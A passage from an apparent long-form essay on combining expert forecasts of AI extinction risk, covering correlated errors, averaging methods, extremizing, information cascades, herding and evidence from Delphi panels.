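| 0.1 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding 147 people to a panel of 22 barely improves its accuracy. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) likewise say in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

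Experts' judgments can be highly correlated even if the experts never talk to each other. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model experts who each combine several pieces of information into a judgment, and find that the correlation between experts depends most on how closely those pieces are related. Experts who have read the same papers and had the same training can make the same mistakes. Broomell and Budescu report an average correlation of 0.60 among 13 *Time* magazine managers and sales staff who forecast its advertising pages, and correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 in studies of medicine, economics and sports. Such figures can overstate how much experts share errors, because accurate judgments also correlate, and two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1.

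A wide spread of forecasts doesn't show that their errors are independent. If all the skeptics made the same error and all the concerned participants made another, unrelated one, the panel of 22 would provide only as much information as two forecasters, however far apart the camps stayed. We would need evidence about the AI risk panels' actual errors to know whether they were like this.

The effective number can also fall without the panel losing any accuracy. Suppose 22 people with independent errors all move halfway to their mean. The mean is unchanged, so it is as accurate as before. Each person's estimate now contains a little of everyone else's error, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.12. By the formula, the panel is now worth only 6.25 forecasters, but each member's expected squared error has fallen by 72%, which offsets the loss. Anyone who measures correlation after a debate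 and concludes that the panel has lost two thirds of its value is ignoring the change in individual accuracy, which is the same mistake as with the theorem.

### Being wrong in opposite directions

Averaging helps most when people err in opposite directions. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, say that two estimates "bracket" the truth if one is too high and the other too low. If the truth is 10, guesses of 8 and 15 are off by 3.5 on average, while their mean of 11.5 is off by only 1.5. Guesses of 12 and 15 are also off by 3.5 on average, but because both are too high, their mean of 13.5 is off by 3.5 as well. Averaging would still help slightly by squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. Larrick and Soll found that people often wrongly believe that an average of two estimates is only as accurate as the average judge, though fewer make this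 mistake when bracketing is common or easy to see.

Disagreement is most useful when it puts people on opposite sides of the truth, and the distance between the two AI camps doesn't show whether they are. The camps might bracket the probability that the evidence best supports, with one forecast below it and the other above. They can't bracket the outcome of a single event, because it counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and every probability lies between those values. If the best-supported probability is 3%, forecasts of 0.12% and 20% are on either side of it. If it is 40%, both are too low, and preserving their disagreement does little to cancel their errors.

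Even when convergence leaves the mean unchanged, it can make the answer look more certain than it is. Lorenz and colleagues extend bracketing to groups by sorting the estimates and checking how close the truth falls to the middle of the list. If the true answer is 10 and the estimates are 4, 8 and 15, the truth is well within the range, and an outsider can see that the answer is very uncertain. If all three members settled on 9, the mean would still be 9, but the outsider would see unanimous support for a wrong number. A panel that keeps its first-round forecasts can avoid this problem by publishing the original spread, even if its members later agree.

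### Combining 0.12% and 20%

When a panel stays divided, someone else has to combine its forecasts into one number, and the result can depend on the method. If each camp in the 2023 project counts as one forecaster, the skeptics' final median of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% have an arithmetic mean of about 10%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, and the square root of 832 × 4 is about 58, so the combined odds are about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. The two results differ by a factor of about six. If the camps had ended at 3% and 5%, both methods would have given about 4%.

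The arithmetic mean barely depends on how low the skeptics' figure is. If they had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on distinctions between very small probabilities.

Some evidence supports averaging on a logarithmic scale when people disagree by orders of magnitude. Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions such as the population density of Switzerland, which is 184 people per square kilometre. The arithmetic mean of the first answers was 2,644, because a few people guessed far too high, while the geometric mean was 132. Across all the questions, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21% of cases. On a logarithmic scale, the mean was closer in 77%. But the geometric mean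 was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. If AI forecasts have a similar tendency, 1.7% is an underestimate. The questions also had known answers, and forecasts of extinction may not share the particular skew in the students' errors.

Whether moving toward the mean is harmless also depends on the choice of scale, because only the mean that people move toward stays the same. If both camps moved halfway to their arithmetic mean, they would be at about 5% and 15%. The arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise from 1.7% to 8.9%. If they moved halfway to their midpoint in log-odds, they would be at about 0.5% and 6%. The geometric mean of odds would still be 1.7%, but the arithmetic mean would fall to 3.3%.

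Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a similar effect in a computer model. Their simulated people adjust their estimates toward the group's arithmetic mean but are also drawn back toward their own first answers. When a few estimates are very high, this raises the geometric mean, which improves accuracy if it started well below the truth and reduces accuracy if it started above. They conclude that one can't say in general whether social influence helps or harms groups, because the effect depends on how accurate and diverse the group was at the start.

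### How much do the forecasters share?

The best way to combine the forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. Suppose one camp's whole way of thinking about AI is right, the other's is wrong, and an outsider gives each camp an even chance of being right. The outsider's probability is then the arithmetic mean, 10%. If the outsider gave the concerned camp only a one-in-ten chance, the probability would be 2.1%. If both camps were instead reading the same evidence with random errors in log-odds, averaging the log-odds would make more sense and give 1.7%.

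Forecasters may also disagree because they hold different evidence, and then any average of their forecasts can be too cautious. Suppose two doctors both start at 50% that a patient has a disease, and each runs a separate test that takes them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but each test multiplied the odds by 7/3, so someone who saw both results should be at about 84%. If both doctors had read the same test result, 70% would be right. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue more generally that weighted averages don't behave as if they combine the forecasters' information. The usual remedy is extremizing, or pushing the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

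*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) distinguishes two reasons why combined forecasts can be too close to 50%. The first is random error. Someone whose best estimate is 1% can err upward by many percentage points but downward by at most one, so random errors pull the arithmetic mean toward 50%. They don't affect the median and arguably don't affect the mean of the log-odds. The second is unshared information, which makes the mean, the median and the mean of the log-odds all too cautious, because each forecaster allows for their own ignorance without knowing what the others know.

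For AI risk, it is hard to choose the starting probability from which to extremize. The doctors both started at 50%, and combining their forecasts meant adding up how far each test had moved them from there. Suppose the two AI camps held entirely separate evidence. If both had started at 50%, combining the skeptics' 0.12% with the concerned group's 20% would give 0.03%. If both had started at 1%, the result would be 2.9%, because the concerned group's evidence would have raised the probability by more than the skeptics' evidence lowered it. Pushing forecasts away from 50% is sensible only if people would start at 50% without their particular evidence, which is hard to defend for human extinction.

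Anyone who extremizes an average forecast must also decide how far to move it toward 0% or 100%. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, objects that this choice is left to the person combining the forecasts. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when it would be better to make the average less extreme. Past results can guide these choices for ordinary questions, but no forecasts of extinction from AI have been scored.

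The 2023 project gives a reason not to extremize at all. After eight weeks of exchanging arguments, participants could not have had much evidence the others hadn't seen, so their disagreement probably came mostly from different starting assumptions and readings of the same material. If so, the two camps' forecasts contain little separate evidence to combine.

Shared information can also distort an average, because it influences every member's estimate and so gets counted many times. Suppose the true value is 140. Everyone in a large crowd has read a report that says 100, and each person also has private information, which averages 140 across the crowd. If each person gives the report and their private information equal weight, the crowd's average is 120, and adding more people won't improve it. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) try to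 correct for this by asking each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the others' average estimate.

The predictions show what went wrong. Each person knows that the others have read the report, and expects the others' private information to match their own best estimate on average. They therefore predict an average halfway between 100 and their own estimate, and these predictions average 110 across the crowd. The actual average of 120 is higher, a sign that people's private information points above the report. If an analyst knew that everyone used equal weights, they could recover the report's 100 and the private information's average of 140. In practice the weights are unknown, so the analyst has to judge how large a correction to make. Palley and Soll call their method pivoting and found that it can significantly outperform a simple average. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024)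 proposes a more aggressive correction.

The 2022 tournament collected similar predictions for its reciprocal scoring. But pivoting assumes that people mispredict each other's forecasts because of what they privately know. If people who were very worried about AI overestimated others' forecasts enough to raise the panel's average prediction above its actual average forecast, pivoting would lower the combined forecast. That would be a mistake if they overestimated only because they misjudged who else was in the tournament.

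## Can each member update sensibly and the panel still get worse?

People on a panel can end up copying one another even if each of them reasons well and only wants to be right. Someone whose colleague has seen different evidence should give weight to the colleague's answer. But if everyone does this in turn, the later members' own evidence may never reach the group. This herding comes from treating one another's answers as evidence, not from a wish to fit in.

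### How an information cascade starts

An information cascade begins when people do best to copy those before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out this process independently.

Suppose eleven panel members have to answer a yes-or-no question, and nothing they all know favours either answer. Each has a piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. They answer aloud, one after another, without giving reasons. The right answer is no, but Alice and Ben, who go first, both happen to have misleading evidence and say yes. Carla's evidence points to no. By Bayes' rule it doubles the odds of no, but Alice's and Ben's answers each double the odds of yes. Yes is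 still twice as likely as no, so Carla says yes. David can work out that Carla would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was.

If Alice and Ben had disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out and Carla would have started afresh. Suppose also that members who find the two answers equally likely go with their own evidence. The panel then locks in as soon as one answer leads by two. If *p* is the chance that a member's evidence is right, the chance of locking onto the wrong answer is:

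(1 − *p*)² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

For *p* = 2/3 this is 20%. The chance that the panel has locked in is 56% after two answers and 98% after ten.

| How eleven members answer | Chance that the panel is wrong |
|---|---|
| In turn, tossing a coin when the two answers seem equally likely | 29% |
| In turn, following their own evidence when the two answers seem equally likely | 20% |
| Separately, with a majority vote | 12% |

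If seven people voted separately, the majority would be wrong 17% of the time, which is less often than any number of people answering in turn.

Nobody in the queue has a selfish reason to behave differently. A member who ignored the others would be right 67% of the time, while one who joins late and copies is right 80% of the time. But copying hurts everyone further back, because they never learn what the copier knew. Banerjee calls this the herd externality. In his example, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B, and general opinion slightly favours A. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence that B is better, but the one person with evidence for A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels out the first person's, so the second person goes with general opinion and chooses A, and everyone else follows. If the second person had followed their own evidence and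 chosen B, the other 98 would have gone there too.

This is a good argument for stubbornness, and overconfidence can help in the same way. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe how people who overrate their own evidence help those after them, because they act on it when others would choose at random. The first two rows of the table show how large this effect can be. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are wary of explaining real groups' success by their members' irrationality, and suggest treating cascades as a matter of cooperation. On that view, a member who reports their own evidence contributes to a common pool and need not be considered irrational.

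Cascades are also easy to break. However many people have joined one, it rests on a lead of two, so a single public finding as good as one member's evidence is enough to make the next member use their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 how public findings affect a queue of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. The queue ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time without public findings and 98% of the time with about ten spread along it.

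The order of speaking matters too. If the best-informed member goes first, everyone may copy them immediately, leaving the panel only as accurate as that one person. The 2021 survey mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority.

### Probabilities give away more than verdicts

AI risk panels ask for probabilities, which makes a large difference. Alice would have given a 67% chance of yes, and Ben, combining her evidence with his own, would have given 80%. Carla's evidence points the other way, so she would have given 67%. She would have given 89% if her evidence had pointed to yes, so David can tell from her forecast what her evidence was. If everyone continues like this, the eleventh forecast reflects all eleven pieces of evidence. It falls on the wrong side of 50% only 12% of the time, exactly as often as a majority of separate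 votes is wrong.

An average of the eleven forecasts would do worse than the last forecast alone, because Alice's evidence influences all eleven and the last member's evidence influences only one.

Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their survey that when people lose points according to the square of their error, the damage from cascades eventually disappears as the available answers become finer. But if the evidence is weak, the answers may need to be very fine. When each person's evidence is right only 51% of the time, 49 evenly spaced answers from 0% to 100% do no better than three, because everyone still settles on or near 50%. Rounding is a particular problem for very small risks. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% and sees evidence that triples the odds should go to 0.3%, but a form that accepts only whole percentages would record both as 0%. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration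 gave forecasts fine enough to avoid this.

### When one source looks like many

David can reconstruct Carla's evidence only if he knows what she had already heard. In a real discussion, people hear the same claim from several colleagues over several rounds, and rarely know where each colleague got it.

Suppose Alice, Ben and Carla all start at 50%. Alice then reads a report that doubles the odds of yes, while Ben and Carla have no evidence of their own. Alice says 67%. Ben believes her and also says 67%. Carla hears both, takes them for separate pieces of evidence, and doubles the odds twice, getting 80%. In the next round, Alice hears Ben's 67% and Carla's 80% and assumes that they know something she doesn't. She multiplies her own odds of 2 by their 2 and 4 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%, even though the only evidence anyone has is still the report, which justified 67%.

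*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who don't allow for this kind of repetition. In the model, a person's influence on the group depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. On a panel, this would favour the members who post most often or talk to the most people.

Double counting is a mistake that even careful people can make, because avoiding it means keeping track of who heard what from whom. It may also do more lasting harm than a cascade, where everyone can work out that the consensus rests on little evidence. People who double count become more and more certain, even if they exchange exact probabilities. The 2021 survey describes a model in which people see exactly what others believe, treat every earlier answer as independent, and end up highly confident in mistaken beliefs.

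It isn't clear how often people make this mistake. *Social influence and informational independence* cites conflicting experiments. In one, participants gave less weight to other people's opinions when those opinions weren't independent, but in another they didn't adjust for the lack of independence at all.

Double counting could also keep beliefs from changing. If people worried about AI mostly hear from one another, and people who aren't worried do the same, each group may have heard the same few arguments many times before any debate began. Both would then arrive very confident and hard to persuade. Their steadiness would result from earlier herding within each group, though an observer could mistake it for independence.

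### Forecasting for an audience

So far we have assumed that forecasters want only to be right. Professional forecasters also want others to think well of them, and this can push them toward the consensus or away from it.

Banerjee contrasts his model with one that David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published in 1990, in which managers are rewarded for convincing an employer that they are right. Some managers have useful information and others have only noise, and none of them can tell which they have. If useful information tends to point the same way, a manager who contradicts a colleague makes the employer suspect that at least one of them has only noise, while two who agree both look competent. A manager may therefore copy a colleague against their own evidence. This can happen with only two managers, whereas a queue of two in Banerjee's model does as well as could be expected.

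Real forecasters read the same news, so their agreement alone doesn't show that they do this. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) presents a test for financial analysts who forecast company earnings. Analysts who honestly report their median estimate should be too high about half the time, whether their forecast is above or below the consensus. Among analysts whose own estimates are above the consensus, those who shade their forecasts toward it will be too low more than half the time, while those who exaggerate their distance from it will be too high more than half the time. The test also allows for shared information, industry-wide surprises, and news that arrives between forecasts.

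The analysts moved their forecasts too far from the consensus, in the direction of their own information, which economists call anti-herding. One possible motive is that an analyst who only repeats the consensus is easy to replace.

Not all analysts' work shows this pattern. *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2010) found herding in recommendations to buy or sell shares. Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer, which suggests that investors expect analysts to follow one another. The two results may be compatible, because recommendations come in a few broad categories, where cascades form more easily, while earnings forecasts are exact numbers. Analysts may also have different incentives for the two tasks.

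Persistent dissent can therefore be as strategic as agreement. If two forecasters believe 8 and 12 but report 6 and 14 to stand out, their mean is still 10, so the panel's aggregate may be unaffected. But the gap between them looks twice as large as it is, and a reader who judges the panel's uncertainty by that gap will overestimate it. The test by Bernhardt and colleagues needs outcomes, so nobody can run it on forecasts of extinction. Publishing forecasts under aliases, as the 2023 project did, should weaken the motives both to agree and to stand out, although participants may still care what the people on their calls think of them.

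### How stubborn researchers can help a group

The best-known argument that stubborn individuals make better groups comes from the philosophy of science. Kevin Zollman made it in 2010 with a model in which scientists repeatedly choose which method to test, see how well it works, and share the result with the colleagues they are connected to.

Suppose a standard treatment cures half of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows the new one's cure rate. If a clinic tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is a 17% chance that four or fewer recover. If every clinic hears about such a result and sensibly goes back to the standard treatment, nobody collects the evidence that would show the mistake.

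Zollman found two ways to keep doctors from abandoning the better treatment too early. If news travels slowly, some clinics go on testing it because they haven't heard about the failure. If some doctors hold extreme beliefs, disappointing results in ten patients aren't enough to put them off. But the disagreement also has to end once the treatment has had a fair test, and he found that the two remedies together do more harm than either alone. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he writes that they "make the diversity too stable", and the group may then never settle on the better treatment.

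Even a well-chosen delay has drawbacks. In earlier simulations, Zollman (2007) found that communities whose members knew less about one another's results could be more reliable but took longer to reach the right answer. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that mechanisms that keep rival approaches going can do harm when they delay agreement on a successful theory.

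*The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) turned the idea into theorems showing that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. In the paper, a method is good if its chance of choosing the best option approaches certainty as research goes on forever. The theorems assume that no finite run of results can settle which option is best.

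The proof of the first half uses a researcher who tries options at random less often the more results they see from colleagues. Working alone, this researcher explores at stage *n* with probability 1/*n*. Those probabilities add up without limit, so every option gets tested again and again. A researcher who sees three people's results, including their own, explores with probability 1/*n*³, which gives an average of only about 1.2 random tries in total. Researchers who would each eventually have found the best option alone may therefore all stop looking too soon when they share results.

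For the second half, they give every researcher a favourite option. At stage *n*, the researcher tries the favourite with probability 1/*n* and otherwise picks whatever has worked best so far. A researcher working alone may never try anything else if the favourite does well at the start, and so may miss a better option. But if every option is somebody's favourite and results can spread through the whole network, each option keeps getting tested and everyone ends up choosing the best one.

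Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, under which a method must find the best option whatever the researcher's colleagues do. The first half of the thesis fails under this standard, because a group whose members all meet it always succeeds. The second half still holds, because a group of researchers with favourites can succeed without any member meeting the standard, even inside a larger community that uses bad methods.

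These results are about what happens eventually in a fixed network whose members see their neighbours' results accurately. They don't show how long success takes. The researchers with favourites are also much less stubborn than they sound. By stage 100, each sets aside the shared evidence to try their favourite only 1% of the time, and otherwise follows it.

### Do these arguments apply to forecasting panels?

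Information cascades happen only when people can see each other's conclusions but not the reasons behind them. The 2022 tournament asked participants for written rationales as well as probabilities. Its organisers would also still have had the first-round forecasts if all 169 participants had then converged on one figure, so participants didn't need to stick to their initial views to preserve the information in those forecasts.

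Written rationales don't remove the problem entirely. In a queue that Bikhchandani and colleagues consider, each person learns the previous person's evidence as well as their answer, yet wrong cascades can still last forever. People tend to pass on one or two reasons and leave out the rest, including what they heard from others. An AI safety researcher's 20% forecast may reflect years of experience with AI systems that doesn't fit into a team's summary. A panel that converged after reading only the summary could lose some of that information, but the researcher's first-round forecast would still show that they had started much higher.

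The case for independence is stronger while people are still gathering evidence. If collecting evidence takes any time or money, everyone after the first person may stop doing it, according to the survey. The second person's own evidence could at most offset what they learned from the first person's choice, leaving them with a tie, so they copy instead. Similarly, a forecaster who planned to adopt the panel's median anyway would have little reason to spend weeks studying the question. This is a reason to make people commit to their own view early, but not a reason for them to keep it after comparing notes.

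Zollman's argument is harder to apply to forecasters. A doctor who persists with an unpopular treatment produces new data with every patient, but a forecaster doesn't produce any by staying at 20%. Participants in the 2023 project mostly exchanged arguments and existing texts, and their forecasts didn't determine which experiments anyone ran. Stubbornness would have helped the panel only if it had led members to look for evidence that the others would have missed.

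Zollman's models also depend on new results arriving each round, which eventually end the disagreement. No such results exist for human extinction, and the cruxes that resolve by 2030 can settle only part of the dispute. With so little feedback, two camps with extreme beliefs could disagree indefinitely even if they shared everything they knew, and nothing in the models suggests that lasting disagreement would be useful.

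Forecasters can also separate what they investigate from what they report. A concerned participant could spend the next year testing whether AI systems resist being shut down, and in the meantime lower their forecast from 25% to 10% because capable skeptics disagree. If the systems did resist, they could raise it again. Some people may find it hard to spend years studying a danger they have come to think less likely, and that is a fair reason for someone choosing a research career to keep a bold view. The reason is much weaker for a forecaster who spends eight weeks on a question and collects no new data.

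## When Delphi panels converge, are they learning or conforming?

Models of cascades and double counting show how agreement could make a panel worse, but not how often it does. There is a long record of evidence from Delphi panels, which answer the same questions over several rounds and usually converge. If their members converge because they learn from one another, the people on the AI risk panels probably missed a chance to learn by barely changing their minds. Their reluctance to move looks more sensible if Delphi members mostly copy the group.

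### How a Delphi panel works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* describes its purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

*The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes the conventional version, in which a small team writes a questionnaire and sends it to a larger panel. The members answer separately. The team summarises their answers, often as a median and the range that covers the middle half, and sends the summary back with a new questionnaire. Members can then keep or change their first answers. The rounds continue until the panel agrees well enough or its disagreement stops changing, and the team usually reports the final median as the panel's answer.

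RAND designed these steps to avoid the faults of meetings. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three: the people who talk most sway the group even though they rarely know most, much of the talk has little to do with the problem, and members feel pressure to agree. Anonymous answers reduce the influence of dominant members, and a written summary cuts out the irrelevant talk. The median counts every member's final answer, so nobody has to give in.

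Delphi's inventors also expected answers to become more accurate as they converged, since experts who agree seem more likely to be right than experts who don't. Dalkey's data supported this for first answers. The more widely a group's answers were spread, the larger the average error of its median, although the correlation across individual questions was weak (0.26).

### What Dalkey found

In 1968, Dalkey's team paid university students, mostly from UCLA, to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students wouldn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the team could check for accuracy. Groups of 11 to 30 students usually answered 20 questions. Between rounds, the students saw the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000,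 and second answers were much closer together.

Dalkey also had two groups answer again without any feedback, to find out whether a second attempt was enough to improve the median.

| What students received before answering again | Questions where the median improved | Unchanged | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median and quartiles (11 groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Nothing, after 24 hours | 9 | 2 | 9 |
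| Nothing, after half an hour | 4 | 9 | 7 |

With feedback, the median improved on 64% of the questions where it changed, and in each of the eleven groups it improved at least as often as it got worse. Without feedback, there was no gain. When the two groups without feedback later received some, one improved on nine questions and got worse on five, while the other improved on as many as it got worse on, so this comparison is weaker than the main result.

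The gain in accuracy was also small compared with the amount of convergence. To see why, Dalkey looked at what made individual students change their answers. The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, and the bigger the change. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. Dalkey found that the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the truth.

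The truth influenced how the students revised their answers, even though nobody had told them what it was. Dalkey's explanation is that feedback somehow brought out relevant knowledge they hadn't used the first time. Hard questions could also produce some of the effect. When nobody knows much about a question, the answers tend to be far from the truth and people are readier to change them, whether or not they have learned anything.

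Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. For any given spread of answers, the median was further from the truth in the second round than in the first, so anyone who judged the panel's reliability by its spread would have trusted it too much after feedback. When the first-round median was very accurate, feedback on average made it worse. He suggested telling each member only how their answer ranked within the group, which would give them a reason to reconsider but no number to aim for.

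### Holdouts, swingers and the theory of errors

A panel's median changes only if someone crosses it, so members can't improve it just by moving toward it. Even if everyone moved all the way to the median and agreed completely, it would not change.

The mean can change more easily, and Dalkey explained part of the improvement by comparing holdouts, who kept their first answers, with swingers, who moved toward the group. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate, so the swingers' revisions shifted the mean toward the better-informed members. This explanation became known as the theory of errors.

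Suppose the true answer is 10 and five people estimate 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11. The mean and median are both 6. After seeing the median, the two people with the lowest estimates, who know the least, move halfway to it, to 3.5 and 4.5. The mean rises to 6.8, while the median stays at 6 because nobody has crossed it.

Neither swinger learned anything about the subject. Both moved toward the one number they saw, and the mean improved only because they had the worst estimates. If the people at 9 and 11 had moved halfway to the median instead, the mean would have fallen to 5.2. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a panel's members learned from each other. If the person at 3 had heard a good argument and gone to 8, the median would have improved to 8.

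The theory depends on accurate people being more reluctant to change their answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright tested this in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996) and found that forecasters whose first answers were more accurate changed them less.

Confidence was an unreliable guide to who should hold out in Dalkey's experiments. The students who rated their own knowledge or confidence highest were never more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group. The correlation between accuracy and self-rating ranged from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another. If a panel's holdouts are confident but no more accurate than the others, the panel could easily get worse as the others move toward them.

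Dalkey also saw that his explanation was incomplete. After feedback, the number of cases in which the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts rose from 94 to 125. If swingers had only moved toward the group's mean, the holdouts would have remained more accurate than the group on every question where they began that way. Something else was also improving the answers, which is the best sign in his data that some students were using what they knew.

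### Does Delphi beat the alternatives?

Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, has the largest count of Delphi experiments. Delphi panels were more accurate than "statistical groups", in which researchers average the answers of people who never interact, in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi panels were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two.

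If Delphi were no better than simple averaging, it would win 12 or more of 14 decisive studies less than 1% of the time. If it were no better than meetings, it would win at least five of six studies about 11% of the time, so that result is much less secure. Neither count measures how large the gains were, and studies in which Delphi failed may have been harder to publish. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They also warn that laboratory versions differ from the original idea in important ways, including the panel's expertise and the feedback members receive.

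The comparison with averaging matters more here because the first round of a Delphi, before any feedback, already produces a statistical group. The evidence suggests that later rounds usually add something, though perhaps not much. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, work groups used four different methods to forecast sales. All four beat the average of the members' individual forecasts, but some of the greatest improvements came in Delphi's first round.

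Many of the early experiments also used factual questions instead of forecasts. Brockhoff, in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, objected that researchers were using almanac questions to judge how well groups could forecast, without checking that the two tasks were alike. Dalkey describes an early exception, in which Robert Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups' forecasts were more accurate than the other groups' for 13 indicators and less accurate for two. Campbell then had the groups discuss some of the forecasts face to face. Discussion made the Delphi groups' forecasts worse in seven of nine cases, but improved the other groups' forecasts in six of nine.

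### The evidence for conformity

A panel member who sees only a median has no new arguments or facts to weigh. Unless the median prompts them to rethink the question, any move toward it is conformity, though it can still be reasonable. Convergence under this kind of feedback is almost certain to involve a lot of conformity. Critics of Delphi have sometimes confused whether panel members conform with whether conforming makes the panel less accurate.

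In *Delphi Assessment*, an early critique published as a RAND report, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and said nobody should use it until experiments had shown its methods to be sound. His criticism concerned scientific standards and doesn't establish how much of the convergence comes from conformity.

In a 1991 review of studies in which panels estimated quantities, Fred Woudenberg concluded that panels reach consensus mainly because the group's figures put pressure on members to conform. He found no evidence that they reach it by spreading information, or that Delphi was more accurate than other methods. Rowe and Wright's later count is more favourable to Delphi, at least against simple averaging. Woudenberg could still be right about conformity if Delphi does improve accuracy, because the theory of errors shows how a panel can become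 more accurate even when swingers simply follow the group.

Later experiments tried to separate the reasons people change their answers. *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, by Rowe, Wright and Andy McColl (2005), examined the effects of majorities, expertise and confidence. *Improving the Delphi process*, by Bolger and Wright (2011), reviewed research on these influences and concluded that pressure toward consensus persists even when answers are anonymous. Panel members may treat a colleague's confidence as a mark of status even when it is a poor guide to what the colleague knows. Consensus also seems to strongly influence the final answer, making that answer less accurate when a minority is right.

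In the same review, however, Bolger and Wright note that people who receive advice usually revise their judgments too little. Both findings can be true, because someone can revise too little and still follow the majority instead of the best argument when they do revise.

In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants answered multiple-choice questions over several rounds and saw only a summary of the group's answers. The summaries swayed them substantially, even though they had an incentive to admit when they didn't know instead of guessing.

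In another study, Bolger and colleagues (2011) used forecasts of Australian rules football matches to examine whether Delphi makes panels more accurate or just produces consensus. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports that the less confident forecasters in that study were more likely to change their minds. That would help a panel whose least confident members are also its least accurate, but Dalkey's results show that we can't assume they are. The football study also scored forecasts against expert pundits' expectations instead of match results, because a good forecast can fail through bad luck. A panel could therefore score well by sharing the pundits' mistakes.

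### Would people follow a majority that was always against them?

The 2023 experiment by Bolger and colleagues is the most direct recent test, and its participants hardly conformed. They recruited 252 people online and asked them ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After answering, each person saw 6 to 18 answers from earlier participants, with reasons. Two thirds of these answers always disagreed with the person's own.

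At most, just over one answer in ten changed. Larger groups didn't have steadily more influence. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were more likely to switch, but those who had been less confident at the start were not. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced out, so accuracy didn't improve.

The design set the majority against everyone, whether they were right or wrong, which made it worthless as evidence, so this result doesn't show a failure to learn. People who followed the majority would have abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones. Most first answers were right on eight of the ten questions, and they were evenly split on the other two, so following the majority would have produced more new mistakes than corrections.

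About as many people switched from a wrong answer to the right one as the reverse, so people who started out wrong must have been more likely to switch. If a third of the first answers were wrong, for example, the people who gave them switched about twice as often as the rest. The reasons they read may have helped them, but ten questions are too few to be sure, and on one question far more people switched to the wrong answer than to the right one.

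The experiment is also a limited guide to ordinary panels. Its yes-or-no format meant people could only keep or reverse their answers, while someone forecasting a probability can adjust it slightly. Bolger and colleagues say that real Delphi surveys tend to produce much more change than they found, and suspect their task or their participants explain the difference.

### Numbers or reasons

If members conform because they see only numbers, organisers could show them each other's reasons as well. The results of doing so are mixed.

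Dalkey found no benefit from sharing reasons. In one experiment, students whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group had to explain them, and everyone saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. Their group improved no more than a comparison group that saw only numbers. In an earlier experiment that also included reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that. But these students were guessing at almanac facts and had little to tell each other. Dalkey noted that the feedback contained only more opinions, and that factual information might have had a different effect.

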